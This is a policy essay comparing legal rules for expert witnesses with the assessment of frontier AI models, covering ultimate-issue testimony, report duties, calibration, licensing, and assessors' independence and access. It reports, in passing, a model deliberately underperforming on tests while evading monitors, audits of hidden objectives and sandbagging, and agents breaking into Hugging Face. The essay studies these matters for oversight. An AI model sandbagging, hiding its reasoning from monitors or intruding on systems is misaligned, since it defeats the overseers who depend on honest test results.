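American courts once barred witnesses from giving an opinion on the "ultimate issue", the question that the jury had to answer. Rule 704 of the Federal Rules of Evidence abolished that bar in 1975. The rule's committee, whose notes appear in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Rule 704. Opinion on Ultimate Issue* (2010), thought that the bar mostly deprived juries of useful information. Under the bar, courts sometimes made doctors say that an accident "might or could" have caused an injury when they believed that it did. Experts who assess AI systems could develop a similar habit of saying that a threshold breach "cannot be ruled out". The phrase is accurate when the evidence is unclear, but it misleads if the expert is 90% sure that the model has crossed the threshold.

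The committee didn't want experts telling juries what result to reach. In its example of a dispute over a will, a lawyer may ask an expert whether the dead man could understand what he owned, knew who would naturally inherit, and could form a rational plan for sharing out his property, but not whether he "had capacity to make a will". The answer to the permitted question is just as decisive, and the jury can see which test the expert applied. Someone instructing an AI assessor could likewise ask about each part of the threshold instead of whether the model is "Critical".

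In 1984, after a jury found John Hinckley, who had shot President Reagan, not guilty by reason of insanity, Congress added an exception. The current wording, in Counsel Stack's *Federal Rules of Evidence*, bars an expert in a criminal case from stating an opinion on whether the defendant had a mental state that forms part of the crime or the defence.

The exception has proved awkward because a clear enough finding can settle the ultimate issue by itself. *Deceptions to the Rule on Ultimate Issue Testimony* recounts an exchange about a hypothetical mother who killed her child believing she was killing the devil. The psychiatrist Seymour Halleck said the expert's job was to report that she had truly mistaken her victim's identity. Senator Arlen Specter asked whether that would necessarily mean she had not intended to kill her child.

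Lawyers have also found ways around the exception. Buchanan's *Psychiatric Evidence on the Ultimate Issue* describes inconsistent rulings and attempts to introduce the same testimony by inviting jurors to draw the inference themselves. In *Diaz v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court allowed an expert to testify that most drug couriers know what they are carrying, because he had not said whether Diaz knew. According to Bracewell's *Diaz and Gorsuch Dissent* (2025), Justice Jackson pointed out that defendants could do the same by calling experts to say that people in their position probably lacked the required mental state.

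An expert assessing an AI model under a similar ban could write that every earlier model with such a score turned out to be able to attack hardened systems, and leave the reader to infer that this one can too. A ban on stating the conclusion would therefore change little when the evidence is clear. It would matter more when the criterion is vague or the evidence is mixed, which is when a non-specialist most needs help.

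### What a proper expert report contains

English civil courts put more effort into regulating how experts reach and explain their opinions. Expert Witness Institute's *The Ikarian Reefer* traces the current rules to a 1993 judgment in a shipowner's insurance claim, in which Mr Justice Cresswell listed the duties of expert witnesses. Under Ministry of Justice's *Part 35*, an expert's duty to help the court overrides any obligation to whoever instructs or pays her. The accompanying practice direction from the Ministry of Justice requires her to address her report to the court and to include:

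- her qualifications, and the literature or other material she relied on;
- the substance of her instructions and the facts behind her opinion, making clear which of them she knows at first hand;
- who carried out each test, what qualifies them, and whether she supervised it;
- the range of opinion on the question, if there is one, and the reasons for her own view;
- any qualification that she attaches to her opinion;
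- a summary of her conclusions;
- a statement that she understands her duty to the court and has complied with it.

She must also sign a statement of truth, and she risks proceedings for contempt of court if she signs it without honestly believing it.

Most of this would apply easily to AI. An expert's instructions matter because a developer can get a reassuring answer by asking a narrow question, such as whether the model can complete an attack in two days with its safety training left on. The report should show who ran each test because reviewers often rely on the developer's results. If the expert leaves this out, the expert's judgement and the developer's results look like separate evidence even though both rest on the same tests.

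Experts are less reliable at describing the range of opinion. According to Bagot's *Expert Reports* (2022), many give only their own view, and others in the case often overlook the omission. The *Guidance for the instruction of experts in civil claims* (Judiciary of England and Wales, 2014) suggests that an expert who has no published source should estimate what other experts would conclude and make clear that the estimate is her own. AI assessors would often have to do this, since they may be judging a model that few other outsiders have seen.

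An expert's statement of limits should cover problems with the tests as well as gaps in her own knowledge. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when researchers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without them noticing. This doesn't show that Astra does so of its own accord. But an expert who relies on a low score from a similar model should say how she checked for deliberate underperformance, or that she couldn't.

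English experts must also tell all the parties promptly if they change their view on something material. Published AI assessments can change too. OpenAI expanded its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after releasing it, saying more about the limits of its alignment tests and adding that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. A decision-maker who had relied on the first version would want to know about that change.

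The duty to the court is harder to copy for AI assessors. A useful test of independence in the guidance is whether the expert would give the same opinion if another party gave her the same instructions. Speaight, a barrister, argued that Cresswell's principles leave contradictions in the expert's role unresolved. But an expert in an English court at least owes a duty to someone other than her client, whereas an AI assessor's client is usually also the decision-maker. Inside a company, the closest substitute for the court would be a board committee that can overrule the executives. An assessor could address her report to that committee instead of the team that hired her.

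### A specimen opinion

Suppose a developer asks an outside security researcher whether an invented system, Model M, meets a simplified version of OpenAI's Critical threshold. The threshold is met if the model "can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human intervention". Her report to the board's safety committee might read as follows.

> 1. *Instructions.* The developer asked me whether Model M meets the threshold. It gave me nine days with a version it had trained not to refuse dangerous tasks.
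>
> 2. *Qualifications.* I have spent eleven years finding flaws in browsers and operating systems. I know much less about industrial controllers, the computers that run factories and power stations.
>
> 3. *Findings.* Under my supervision, two colleagues gave the model ten attempts at each of 12 fully updated products: four browsers, four operating systems and four controllers. It built a working attack on an unknown flaw in three browsers, two operating systems and no controllers. In one of these five cases a colleague restarted a crashed tool. Nobody intervened in the other four.
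>
> 4. *Assumption.* The developer told me that this version is as capable as the one it plans to release. I could not check that.
>
> 5. *Opinion.* I am about 95% sure that the model can break into well-defended browsers and operating systems without a specialist's help. I am unsure about controllers. The model failed all 40 attempts, but our tools for them were poor, and I cannot rule out deliberate underperformance.
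>
> 6. *Answer.* If "many" means several widely used products of more than one kind, I put the chance that the model meets the threshold at about 95%. If "many" means most kinds of critical system, including industrial ones, I put it at about 30%. Restarting the tool does not affect either answer.
>
> 7. *Range of opinion.* I know of no published survey, so this is my own estimate. Most specialists would agree with me about browsers and operating systems. On the wider meaning of "many", some would say 10% because controllers run unusual software, and others would say 60% because they would expect better tools to close the gap.
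>
> 8. *What would change my mind.* One working attack on a controller would raise the 30% considerably. The 95% would fall if someone showed that the flaws were already public when we ran the tests.
>
> 9. *Duty.* The developer is paying me, but my duty is to help the committee reach the right answer. I would give the same opinion if one of the developer's critics had asked me the same question.

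The researcher has answered the question she was asked. The committee still has to decide what "many" means and how sure it needs to be. If it requires safeguards whenever a crossing is more likely than not, whether Model M needs them depends on what "many" means, because the chance is 95% on one reading and 30% on the other. If it requires safeguards whenever the chance is above 10%, Model M needs them on either reading.

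### Whether experts should answer the final question

The main argument for leaving the final question to the decision-maker is that the question involves value judgements. A virologist can estimate how much a model would help a novice, but she has no special authority on how much help is too much, or on how many medical discoveries it is worth delaying to avoid a small chance of an epidemic. Someone accountable to the public or a board should make those judgements. If the expert answers only "yes, it meets the threshold", she may have made them herself without others noticing, and perhaps without realising it.

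On the other hand, the decision-maker may be unable to judge alone whether an expert's findings mean that a threshold has been met. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold depends on whether a model can "functionally substitute" for rare specialists in weapons development. A company officer who learns that the model designed RNA sequences better than most human experts still can't tell whether it meets the threshold, because he doesn't know how much of a specialist's work consists of designing sequences. Some injury compensation schemes address this problem by making a medical panel's opinion binding.

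It is fairly safe to leave the final conclusion to a disability judge, because she has no stake in the claim. An AI developer ruling on its own model does have a stake, and if the expert stops short of saying whether the model meets the threshold, the developer can choose whichever reading of the threshold suits it. The American rule protects the decision-maker's authority, which deserves less protection when the decision-maker has an interest in the outcome.

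I think it is best for experts to answer the final question conditionally, as the researcher does in paragraph 6. English guidance already tells experts to give a separate opinion on each version of the facts when the parties disagree, and to leave the court to decide which is true. An expert may favour one version if her expertise makes the other improbable, provided she gives reasons. Doing the same for disputed meanings would be a modest extension. A security researcher could add, for example, that nobody in her field would count restarting a crashed tool as human intervention in an attack.

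An expert giving a conditional answer on Astra might have said that the published findings support the ruling if "many" hardened critical systems means several important products of different kinds, since they cover a browser, an operating system, mobile systems and a database. The findings are not enough if "many" means most of the systems that hospitals, banks and power grids depend on, though Astra might still meet the threshold's alternative condition. OpenAI's ruling implies that it either accepted something like the first reading or relied on the alternative condition, and with a conditional report it would have had to say which.

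Conditional answers can become too numerous to use. If three terms are vague and each has two readings, there are eight combinations, and eight answers may help an officer no more than none. The expert can reduce the number by reporting only the readings that change the result. She should also explain what each reading would mean in practice, such as which attackers could do what, so that a non-specialist can choose between them.

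A more serious objection is that a developer who sees the expert's answer under each reading of the threshold can pick the reading that lets it release the model. The decision-maker can guard against this by fixing the threshold's meaning before the results arrive. If an ambiguity emerges only afterwards, the developer could publish the reading it chose, its reasons, and the expert's answer under the reading it rejected.

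## Who counts as an expert

The security researcher in the specimen opinion gave the committee her eleven years of experience, a description of her tests and a probability of 95%. Her experience is a credential, and her tests are a method that may or may not be reliable. The committee has little reason to trust the 95% without a record showing that the things she calls 95% likely turn out to be true about 95% of the time, and she didn't supply one.

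Credentials do not prove that someone has a good method or a good record. A distinguished virologist can rely on a poor test, and someone who tests well can still be far too confident about what the results mean.

### How American courts screen experts

Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a witness can qualify as an expert through "knowledge, skill, experience, training, or education". The standard is generous, and most of the legal argument is about the expert's method.

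In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), two children with birth defects sued the maker of Bendectin, a drug their mothers had taken for morning sickness. Lower courts rejected the families' experts because other scientists did not generally accept their methods. The Supreme Court held that judges must instead decide for themselves whether an expert's method is reliable, and it suggested some questions:

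- Can the method be tested, and has anyone tested it?
- Have other specialists reviewed it, for example before publication?
- What is its known or potential error rate, and do standards control how people use it?
- Do specialists in the field generally accept it?

*General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) extended judges' review to the expert's conclusion. Robert Joiner, an electrician with lung cancer, blamed chemicals called PCBs. His experts relied partly on studies in which infant mice developed tumours after researchers injected them with massive doses. The Court held that a judge may reject an opinion if there is "too great an analytical gap" between it and the data.

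*Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended the judge's duty to check the reliability of expert testimony to experts who rely on experience instead of science. An engineer who had worked for Michelin examined a burst tyre and blamed a defect. He treated a tyre as defective if he found fewer than two of four signs of misuse. The Court did not doubt his qualifications, but it found no evidence that other experts used this rule or that it worked.

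A December 2023 amendment to US Federal Rule of Evidence 702 made clear that whoever calls an expert must show that the opinion more likely than not meets the rule's requirements, including that it rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods and applies those methods reliably to the case. Some judges had been leaving the jury to decide whether the methods were applied reliably.

### The same questions asked of AI evaluation

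The best way to test a method for evaluating AI models is to try it on a model whose abilities or aims are already known. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which had less access to the model and its training data, did not.

A later experiment involving the UK AI Security Institute, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), was less encouraging. One team prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed in certain conditions, and a second team tried to identify them but could not do so reliably.

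These experiments are too small to give a useful error rate, but they show how to measure one. An assessor needs separate rates for missing a dangerous ability and for reporting one that isn't there, and the confidence interval around a model's score provides neither.

Few standards exist for AI evaluations and audits. OpenAI told NPR that there are currently none for embedded evaluations, according to the story carried by Boise State Public Radio. California's new law on AI auditors requires them to follow widely recognised industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

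Test results support some conclusions about a model more directly than others. A working attack on a browser comes close to showing that the model can attack browsers, while success at designing RNA sequences falls far short of showing that it could replace a team of weapons specialists. The tester's error rate also matters much less for a working attack, which others can rerun, than for a report that the model failed.

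A safety committee would do better to ask every expert the *Daubert* questions than to copy the courts and exclude every opinion that fails them. It should demand the best answers from experts who say the model is safe. In a lawsuit, excluding a weak opinion hurts the side that needed it, but if a committee ignored an imperfect test that suggested danger, the public would bear the risk.

### One threshold may need several experts

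At a disability hearing, the judge may call two kinds of expert, each with knowledge the other lacks. If the claimant is a warehouse worker with a damaged spine, a medical expert could explain how long she can sit and how much she can lift. A vocational expert would then say whether someone with those limits could do her old job, and how many other jobs in the national economy she could do.

The two also differ in how easily others can check their work. Another doctor can look at the same scan. In *Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019), a vocational expert testified that a former construction worker could work as a bench assembler or a sorter, and that there were 240,000 and 120,000 of those jobs respectively. She had relied partly on her own surveys, which she refused to hand over because they came from confidential client files. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that her refusal did not automatically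 disqualify her evidence. Disability hearings do not follow the federal rules of evidence, so *Daubert* did not apply. Under an agency ruling that took effect in January 2025, vocational experts should identify their sources and explain their general approach to estimating job numbers.

Assessing a biological weapons threshold also requires several kinds of expertise. A machine-learning engineer can judge whether the testers drew out the model's full abilities. A virologist can say which laboratory steps novices usually fail at, and an intelligence analyst may know what materials and skills a real group could obtain. If the virologist assumes that a badly prompted model did its best, her conclusion will be unreliable despite her expertise.

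METR, the most prominent outside assessor, has said that it lacked the expertise to check claims about weapons and cyber research. OpenAI's four embedded assessors don't make up for this, because the tasks ITPro lists for them concern alignment and monitoring, not whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

Guidelines from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, call for a still wider range of skills. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that the guidelines mention privacy, mental health, cybersecurity and physical safety, and recommend examining the incentives inside AI companies. An assessor judging one capability threshold needs far fewer skills, but she should say which of the necessary ones her team lacks.

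### Who certifies assessors in California

California has begun to decide who may assess AI systems. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws in September 2026. One creates a register that auditors must join before doing certain work, and the other creates a more selective status that they may apply for.

CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), which reproduces the first law, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2029 to set up the register. From that date, nobody may offer or carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering. Such an audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs in order to comply with state law. It is unclear how far this definition covers capability tests. A researcher who tries to make a model break into a browser is not obviously auditing a company's controls. However, Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to follow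 their own published frameworks, so a test that a developer commits to in its framework might count.

Under the second law, set out in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an auditor can apply to become an "independent verification organization" by demonstrating expertise in assessing risk and choosing assessment methods. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria. The law does not require any developer to hire one of these organisations.

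The two laws ask for plenty of evidence about credentials and method:

| | AB 1405: registered auditor | SB 813: verification organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Relevant certifications, and staff who together have the skills for the audit | Qualifications, and staff with enough technical expertise |
| Method | Standards applied, and the basis for any claim that its protocols are accurate, reliable or valid | Proposed benchmarks, metrics and methods |
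| Record of being right | No specific requirement | No specific requirement |

AB 1405 sensibly applies its competence rule to the team as a whole, and requires auditors to disclose anything within the audit's scope that they did not assess. Licensed accountants can satisfy the rule by following their profession's standards. Those standards also require competence, but an accountancy licence is poor evidence that someone can tell whether a model is underperforming on purpose.

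The agency could still ask for a record of accuracy, because SB 813 sets only the minimum the agency must consider. It may have to decide soon, as Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* reports that an executive order brought forward the deadlines to 1 May 2027 for the SB 813 criteria and 1 December 2027 for key work on the register.

The same order convened four experts to recommend further changes. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) names them as Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer; Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI alignment and regulation at Johns Hopkins; Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office; and Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who advised the US AI Safety Institute. Their expertise is mainly in governance,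 which suits the task of designing a system of oversight, but they would need help to judge a model against a cyber threshold.

The agency's report, written in consultation with the group, came out in November. It recommends making independent testing mandatory at every stage from training to deployment. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state would license verification organisations and could revoke the licence of any that lacked enough technical expertise or independence. The organisations would turn the state's standards into testing procedures, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. All of these measures need new legislation.

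### How the EU chooses its panel

The European Union appoints individual experts instead of certifying organisations. Article 68 of its AI Act sets up a scientific panel to advise the AI Office and alert it to serious risks. The AI Office is the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose models. The Commission selects the panel's members and must ensure a fair balance of gender and geography. Members must have up-to-date scientific or technical expertise in AI, be independent of every AI provider, and be able to work "diligently, accurately and objectively". The implementing regulation of March 2025 allows up to 60 members.

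A panel that size can cover many fields, but only if its members are chosen with that in mind. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technology, responded to the draft regulation in *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024). It wanted the rules to name the fields, including training methods, model evaluation, safety engineering and cybersecurity. It also opposed filling vacancies from a reserve list, arguing that a new call for candidates would find people with more recent experience.

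The institute supported guaranteeing a place to each country in the EU and the European Free Trade Association where a suitable candidate applied. By its count, this would leave 29 of the panel's 60 places. Its proposed wording also reserved at least four-fifths of the panel for nationals of countries in the European Economic Area, so no more than 12 members could come from elsewhere. Such a rule makes the panel more representative of the people it serves, but it limits recruitment from the United States and Britain, where many of the people who have tested frontier models work.

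Article 68 requires an ability to work "accurately", which is the closest it comes to requiring a track record. It does not specify how the Commission should check whether a candidate has that ability.

### Testing an expert's calibration

An expert is *calibrated* if the probabilities she gives match how often she turns out to be right. Of all the claims she calls 70% likely, about 70% should be true. She has to answer many questions to show this, because a single result could be one of the times when something with a 5% chance happens.

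The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method for doing this, called the classical model, and analysts have used it on subjects such as volcanic eruptions and nuclear safety. Before asking about the quantity of interest, the analyst asks *seed questions*, whose answers the analyst knows, or soon will, but the expert doesn't. For each question, the expert gives three numbers: one she thinks the true value has a 5% chance of falling below, one it has a 50% chance of falling below, and one it has a 5% chance of exceeding.

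These numbers divide the possible answers into four ranges, with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. Over 20 questions, a calibrated expert should on average find one answer below her low value, nine in each of the middle ranges and one above her high value. The analyst measures how far the actual proportions, s, depart from the expected ones, p:

I(s, p) = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

He then multiplies this by twice the number of questions and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. This gives a score from 0 to 1, which is roughly the chance that a calibrated expert would do at least this badly.

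Suppose that two security researchers answer 20 seed questions. The correct answers fall 2, 8, 9 and 1 in the first researcher's four ranges, which gives her a score of about 0.83. They fall 5, 5, 6 and 4 in the second researcher's ranges, which gives him a score of about 0.001. Nine answers fall in his two outer ranges, where only about two should, so he is probably overconfident, even if his career is impressive. Many experts in real studies are overconfident too.

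An expert could keep a good calibration score by giving uselessly wide ranges, so the model also includes a score that is higher for narrower ranges. The analyst multiplies the two scores to set each expert's weight in the combined answer, and gives no weight to experts below a chosen calibration cut-off.

AI assessors could easily supply seed questions. Before running a new set of hacking exercises, each could predict how many the model will solve, how much extra training will raise its score, and how often a second team's results will differ. The answers would arrive within days. But an assessor who predicts exercise scores accurately may still be poor at judging whether terrorists could use a model, which no seed question can test directly, so seed questions need to be as close to the real question as safety allows. For a biological weapons threshold, harmless laboratory tasks would be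 better than quizzes.

### How well experts have forecast AI

Forecasts of AI progress have often been too low. In 2021 the researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best score an AI system would have on MATH, a set of competition problems, in mid-2022. They expected about 13%, and the actual figure was about 50%.

These forecasters were not AI specialists, but specialists have made similar mistakes. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts gave an 8.6% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. "Superforecasters", who had excellent forecasting records on other subjects, gave it 2.3%. Systems from two companies did so in July 2025. The experts were closer, so knowledge of the field probably helped, but neither group expected the result.

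In a 2025 study on a question closer to a safety threshold, the same institute surveyed experts in biology and biosecurity. Most did not expect a model to match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test until after 2030. When the institute and SecureBio checked, they found that a model had already done so. In 2026 the institute concluded from recent benchmark results that its median expert was probably still underestimating progress substantially.

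But experts have also overestimated how much AI helps people in practice. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced programmers did some tasks with AI tools from early that year and others without. Economists had predicted that the tools would cut the time needed by 39%, and machine-learning experts had predicted 38%. The programmers took 19% longer with the tools.

So adding a fixed allowance for underestimation to every expert's opinion would be a mistake. An assessor may need to raise her estimate of a model's test score but lower her estimate of how much a model with that score would help an attacker. Unlike these forecasters, she can test the model she is assessing, and the virology result suggests that she should do so before relying on a general impression of what current models can do.

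### Whether licensing would entrench weak methods

One objection to licensing assessors now is that nobody yet knows which methods work. According to Citizen Portal, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce told a hearing on AB 1405 that the bill was premature because the field lacked objective standards for judging auditors. A licence could make a weak test look official, and assessors would then have little reason to replace it.

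Keller Scholl, an AI policy researcher, thinks competition would make this worse. In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, he points to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. The government had certified them, but they gave the safest rating to packages of bad loans, partly because a bank could take its business to a more lenient agency. He expects AI verifiers to do the minimum the state requires, as quickly and cheaply as they can.

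Waiting can also do harm. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on California's frontier AI law, describes a dilemma in which acting too early may entrench ineffective policies, while delay may leave society exposed to serious risks. Developers already choose assessors and rely on their reports, so refusing to license anyone would leave weak methods in use with less scrutiny. SB 813 also lets applicants propose their own methods rather than prescribing one, and it requires the agency to review its criteria regularly as technology and practice change.

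An agency that cannot tell a good method from a bad one may approve both. It could reduce this risk by licensing assessors partly on results. Every year, a public body could give each applicant several models, some of which it had trained to have hidden abilities or aims, and publish how many the applicant missed and how many false alarms it raised. Assessors could then change methods freely as long as their results held up, so the law would not have to fix one test. The models would have to be new each time, and abilities planted for the test may be easier or harder to find than those that arise in ordinary training. But an assessor that did the minimum would risk a bad public score, whereas credit rating agencies faced no similar risk until the loans behind the securities they rated failed.

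## Independence, access and the right to publish

An assessor with a tested method and a good record can still give a developer the answer it was hoping for. The developer may have picked her because she tends to be lenient, shown her only the reassuring half of its logs, or offered her a job. "Independence" is a loose word for what is missing in all these cases, but an outsider can check five parts of it separately:

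1. who selects the assessor and sets her question;
2. who pays her, in money or in kind;
3. who controls the evidence she sees;
4. who can stop or cut what she publishes;
5. what social and career ties she has to the people she is judging.

Independence, access and the right to publish do not always go together. An assessor may take no fee but need permission to publish, or be free to publish but have seen very little of the system.

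A developer's choice of evaluator can distort the result even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose three teams estimate how often a model completes a certain attack. The true rate is 50%, and the teams' estimates vary around it with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If the developer relies on the lowest of the three estimates, its figure will average about 42%. The developer can't know in advance which team's estimate will be lowest, but over several models it can learn which team tends to give the lowest one.

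### Experts who believed they had a side

The best evidence that experts favour whoever hires them comes from forensic psychology. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) trained forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to use two standard tools for judging how dangerous an offender is, then paid 108 of them to score the same case files. They randomly assigned each expert to meet a lawyer who falsely claimed to be working for either the prosecution or the defence.

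Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. The gap varied from file to file, up to 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a gap that size means that a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score the offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias.

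The largest gaps were on the Psychopathy Checklist, which asks the expert to rate traits such as lack of remorse. They were smaller, about 0.4 at most, on the Static-99R, which mostly counts recorded facts such as age and earlier convictions. The same probably holds for AI thresholds. An assessor's loyalties can affect a judgement about whether a model can "functionally substitute" for a weapons specialist much more than a finding about whether an attack on a browser worked.

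The experiment probably understates the problem in court, where lawyers choose their experts and can hire the obliging ones again. But it is harder to say how large the effect would be among AI assessors:

- Every expert in the experiment had a side, and there was no neutral group for comparison. It is therefore unclear whether the prosecution's experts scored too high, the defence's too low, or both.
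- The experts worked alone on finished files. AI assessors usually work in teams and gather much of their own evidence, so colleagues may catch a slanted judgement, or may share the slant.
- A lawyer's expert knows which answer her client wants. An AI assessor knows this too, but she may have entered the field because she fears AI, which would push her the other way.

### Treating doctors and insurers' examiners

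Judges have long suspected doctors of similar loyalties. In *Black & Decker Disability Plan v. Nord* (2003), a worker with a bad back argued that his employer's disability plan should have deferred to his own doctors rather than to the examiner the plan had hired. The US Supreme Court disagreed. It accepted that doctors whom plans hire repeatedly may have an incentive to find workers fit, but thought a treating doctor may favour a finding of disability in a close case. The Court was reasoning about incentives and had no measurement like Murrie's.

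The Social Security Administration has also become less deferential to treating doctors. It used to give a treating doctor's opinion controlling weight if the opinion was well supported and other evidence did not contradict it. For newer claims, it judges every doctor's opinion by the same standards.

In a disability case, the claimant's doctor may overstate her impairment and the insurer's examiner may understate it, so a judge who hears both gets a rough idea of the range. An AI developer's own evaluation team is like the claimant's doctor, and an outside assessor whom the developer chose is more like the insurer's examiner, but both may have reasons to please the developer. If they agree that a model is below a threshold, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between the two doctors would be.

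### Anthropic's three tiers

Developers have a real reason to restrict what assessors see and publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so the company wants outsiders to examine that information and publish reasoned conclusions. Apollo Research similarly argues for an outside assessor who reviews sensitive material and reports only whether the developer's claim holds up. But the less evidence readers can see, the more they have to trust the assessor, which makes the assessor's independence more important.

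Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, argue that effective outside evaluation requires privacy for the assessor as well as the developer, because the assessor needs to keep test questions from the developer. A developer that obtains the questions can train its model on the answers.

In October 2026, Anthropic said it was developing three tiers of access, which Reuters describes as follows:

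- **First tier.** The assessor carries out a narrow investigation and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.
- **Second tier.** The assessor receives more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic may require redactions, which the assessor can challenge in public.
- **Third tier.** The assessor has access similar to an employee's, with much the same publication rights as in the second tier.

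METR's six-person team is in the third tier. It sees roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except for customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (the design of the neural network). Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks of its architecture because assessors may also work for other companies, though it will generally try to share the details when the stakes justify it. Access to these details may matter because a new architecture could let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, leaving monitors less to read.

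Anthropic has no veto over METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories that it set in advance, and METR can say publicly that a redaction was excessive without revealing what Anthropic removed. These terms resulted from hard bargaining. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

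SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in the first tier and needs Anthropic's permission to publish. METR can't fill the gap on weapons, so Anthropic's reassurances on biology depend on SecureBio for now. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review.

### OpenAI's four agreements

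OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the newsletter writer also known as thezvi, reproduces Apollo's account of its terms. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds further details. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, as the article discloses. Apollo's terms differ from METR's at Anthropic in several ways:

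| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Question | How risky the models are, what incidents have occurred and how the company behaves | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice |
| Evidence | Most of what in-house risk assessors see | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; OpenAI can withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
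| Staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information as they would with a colleague | OpenAI approves the contacts, and Apollo must involve the company before any substantive talk with others |
| Redactions | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Right to object | METR can publicly dispute a redaction | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

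Under an attestation rule, Apollo also can't publish something it learned in conversation with an OpenAI employee unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

The rule has some merit, since an engineer's casual remark may be wrong, and a formal statement makes the company answerable for its accuracy. It works less well for claims that only an employee could supply. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her manager cancelled a test after a worrying early result. There may be no document to prove it, and OpenAI would have to confirm a fact that embarrasses it. If OpenAI refused, readers would learn that something was missing, but not whether it was trivial or alarming.

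The other three agreements give the assessors different amounts of freedom. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. METR can set its own priorities within that run and the agreed limits on access. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was narrower than the assessment METR had proposed in October. Transluce has access only to the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. Mowshowitz compares Goodfire's role to contract work for OpenAI.

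Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion but Goodfire declined. This could mean that Goodfire values its independence, or that it has to keep two rival AI companies happy. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, notes that the public announcements don't reveal whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The AI Evaluator Forum's independence standard would require Goodfire to disclose Anthropic's stake if Anthropic still holds it. He contrasts this standard with the rules of two American heart associations, whose guideline panels may let a member with ties to a competing drug company join the discussion but not vote on recommendations that affect that company.

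### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access". Critics think the November terms fall well short of that. According to Boise State Public Radio, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She thinks interviews matter because employees can point out an assessor's blind spots.

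OpenAI replied that it was giving "deep access" to the tools and models most important for assessing key safety claims, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees not yet on the approved list and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally.

Both sides could be right, because they judge access by different standards. To judge whether one training run encouraged deception, Apollo may need data from that run far more than it needs access to Slack. But someone checking whether a company is honest about its risks must be able to find problems that nobody told her to look for, and an approved list of contacts makes that difficult. OpenAI's agreements suit the first task better, but Altman's promise was much closer to the second. Mowshowitz is pleased that the programme exists, since nobody forced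 OpenAI to set it up, but he says it doesn't meet the pledge.

### The dispute over three dismissed researchers

Assessors also depend on employees feeling safe to talk to them. OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang on 1 October, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

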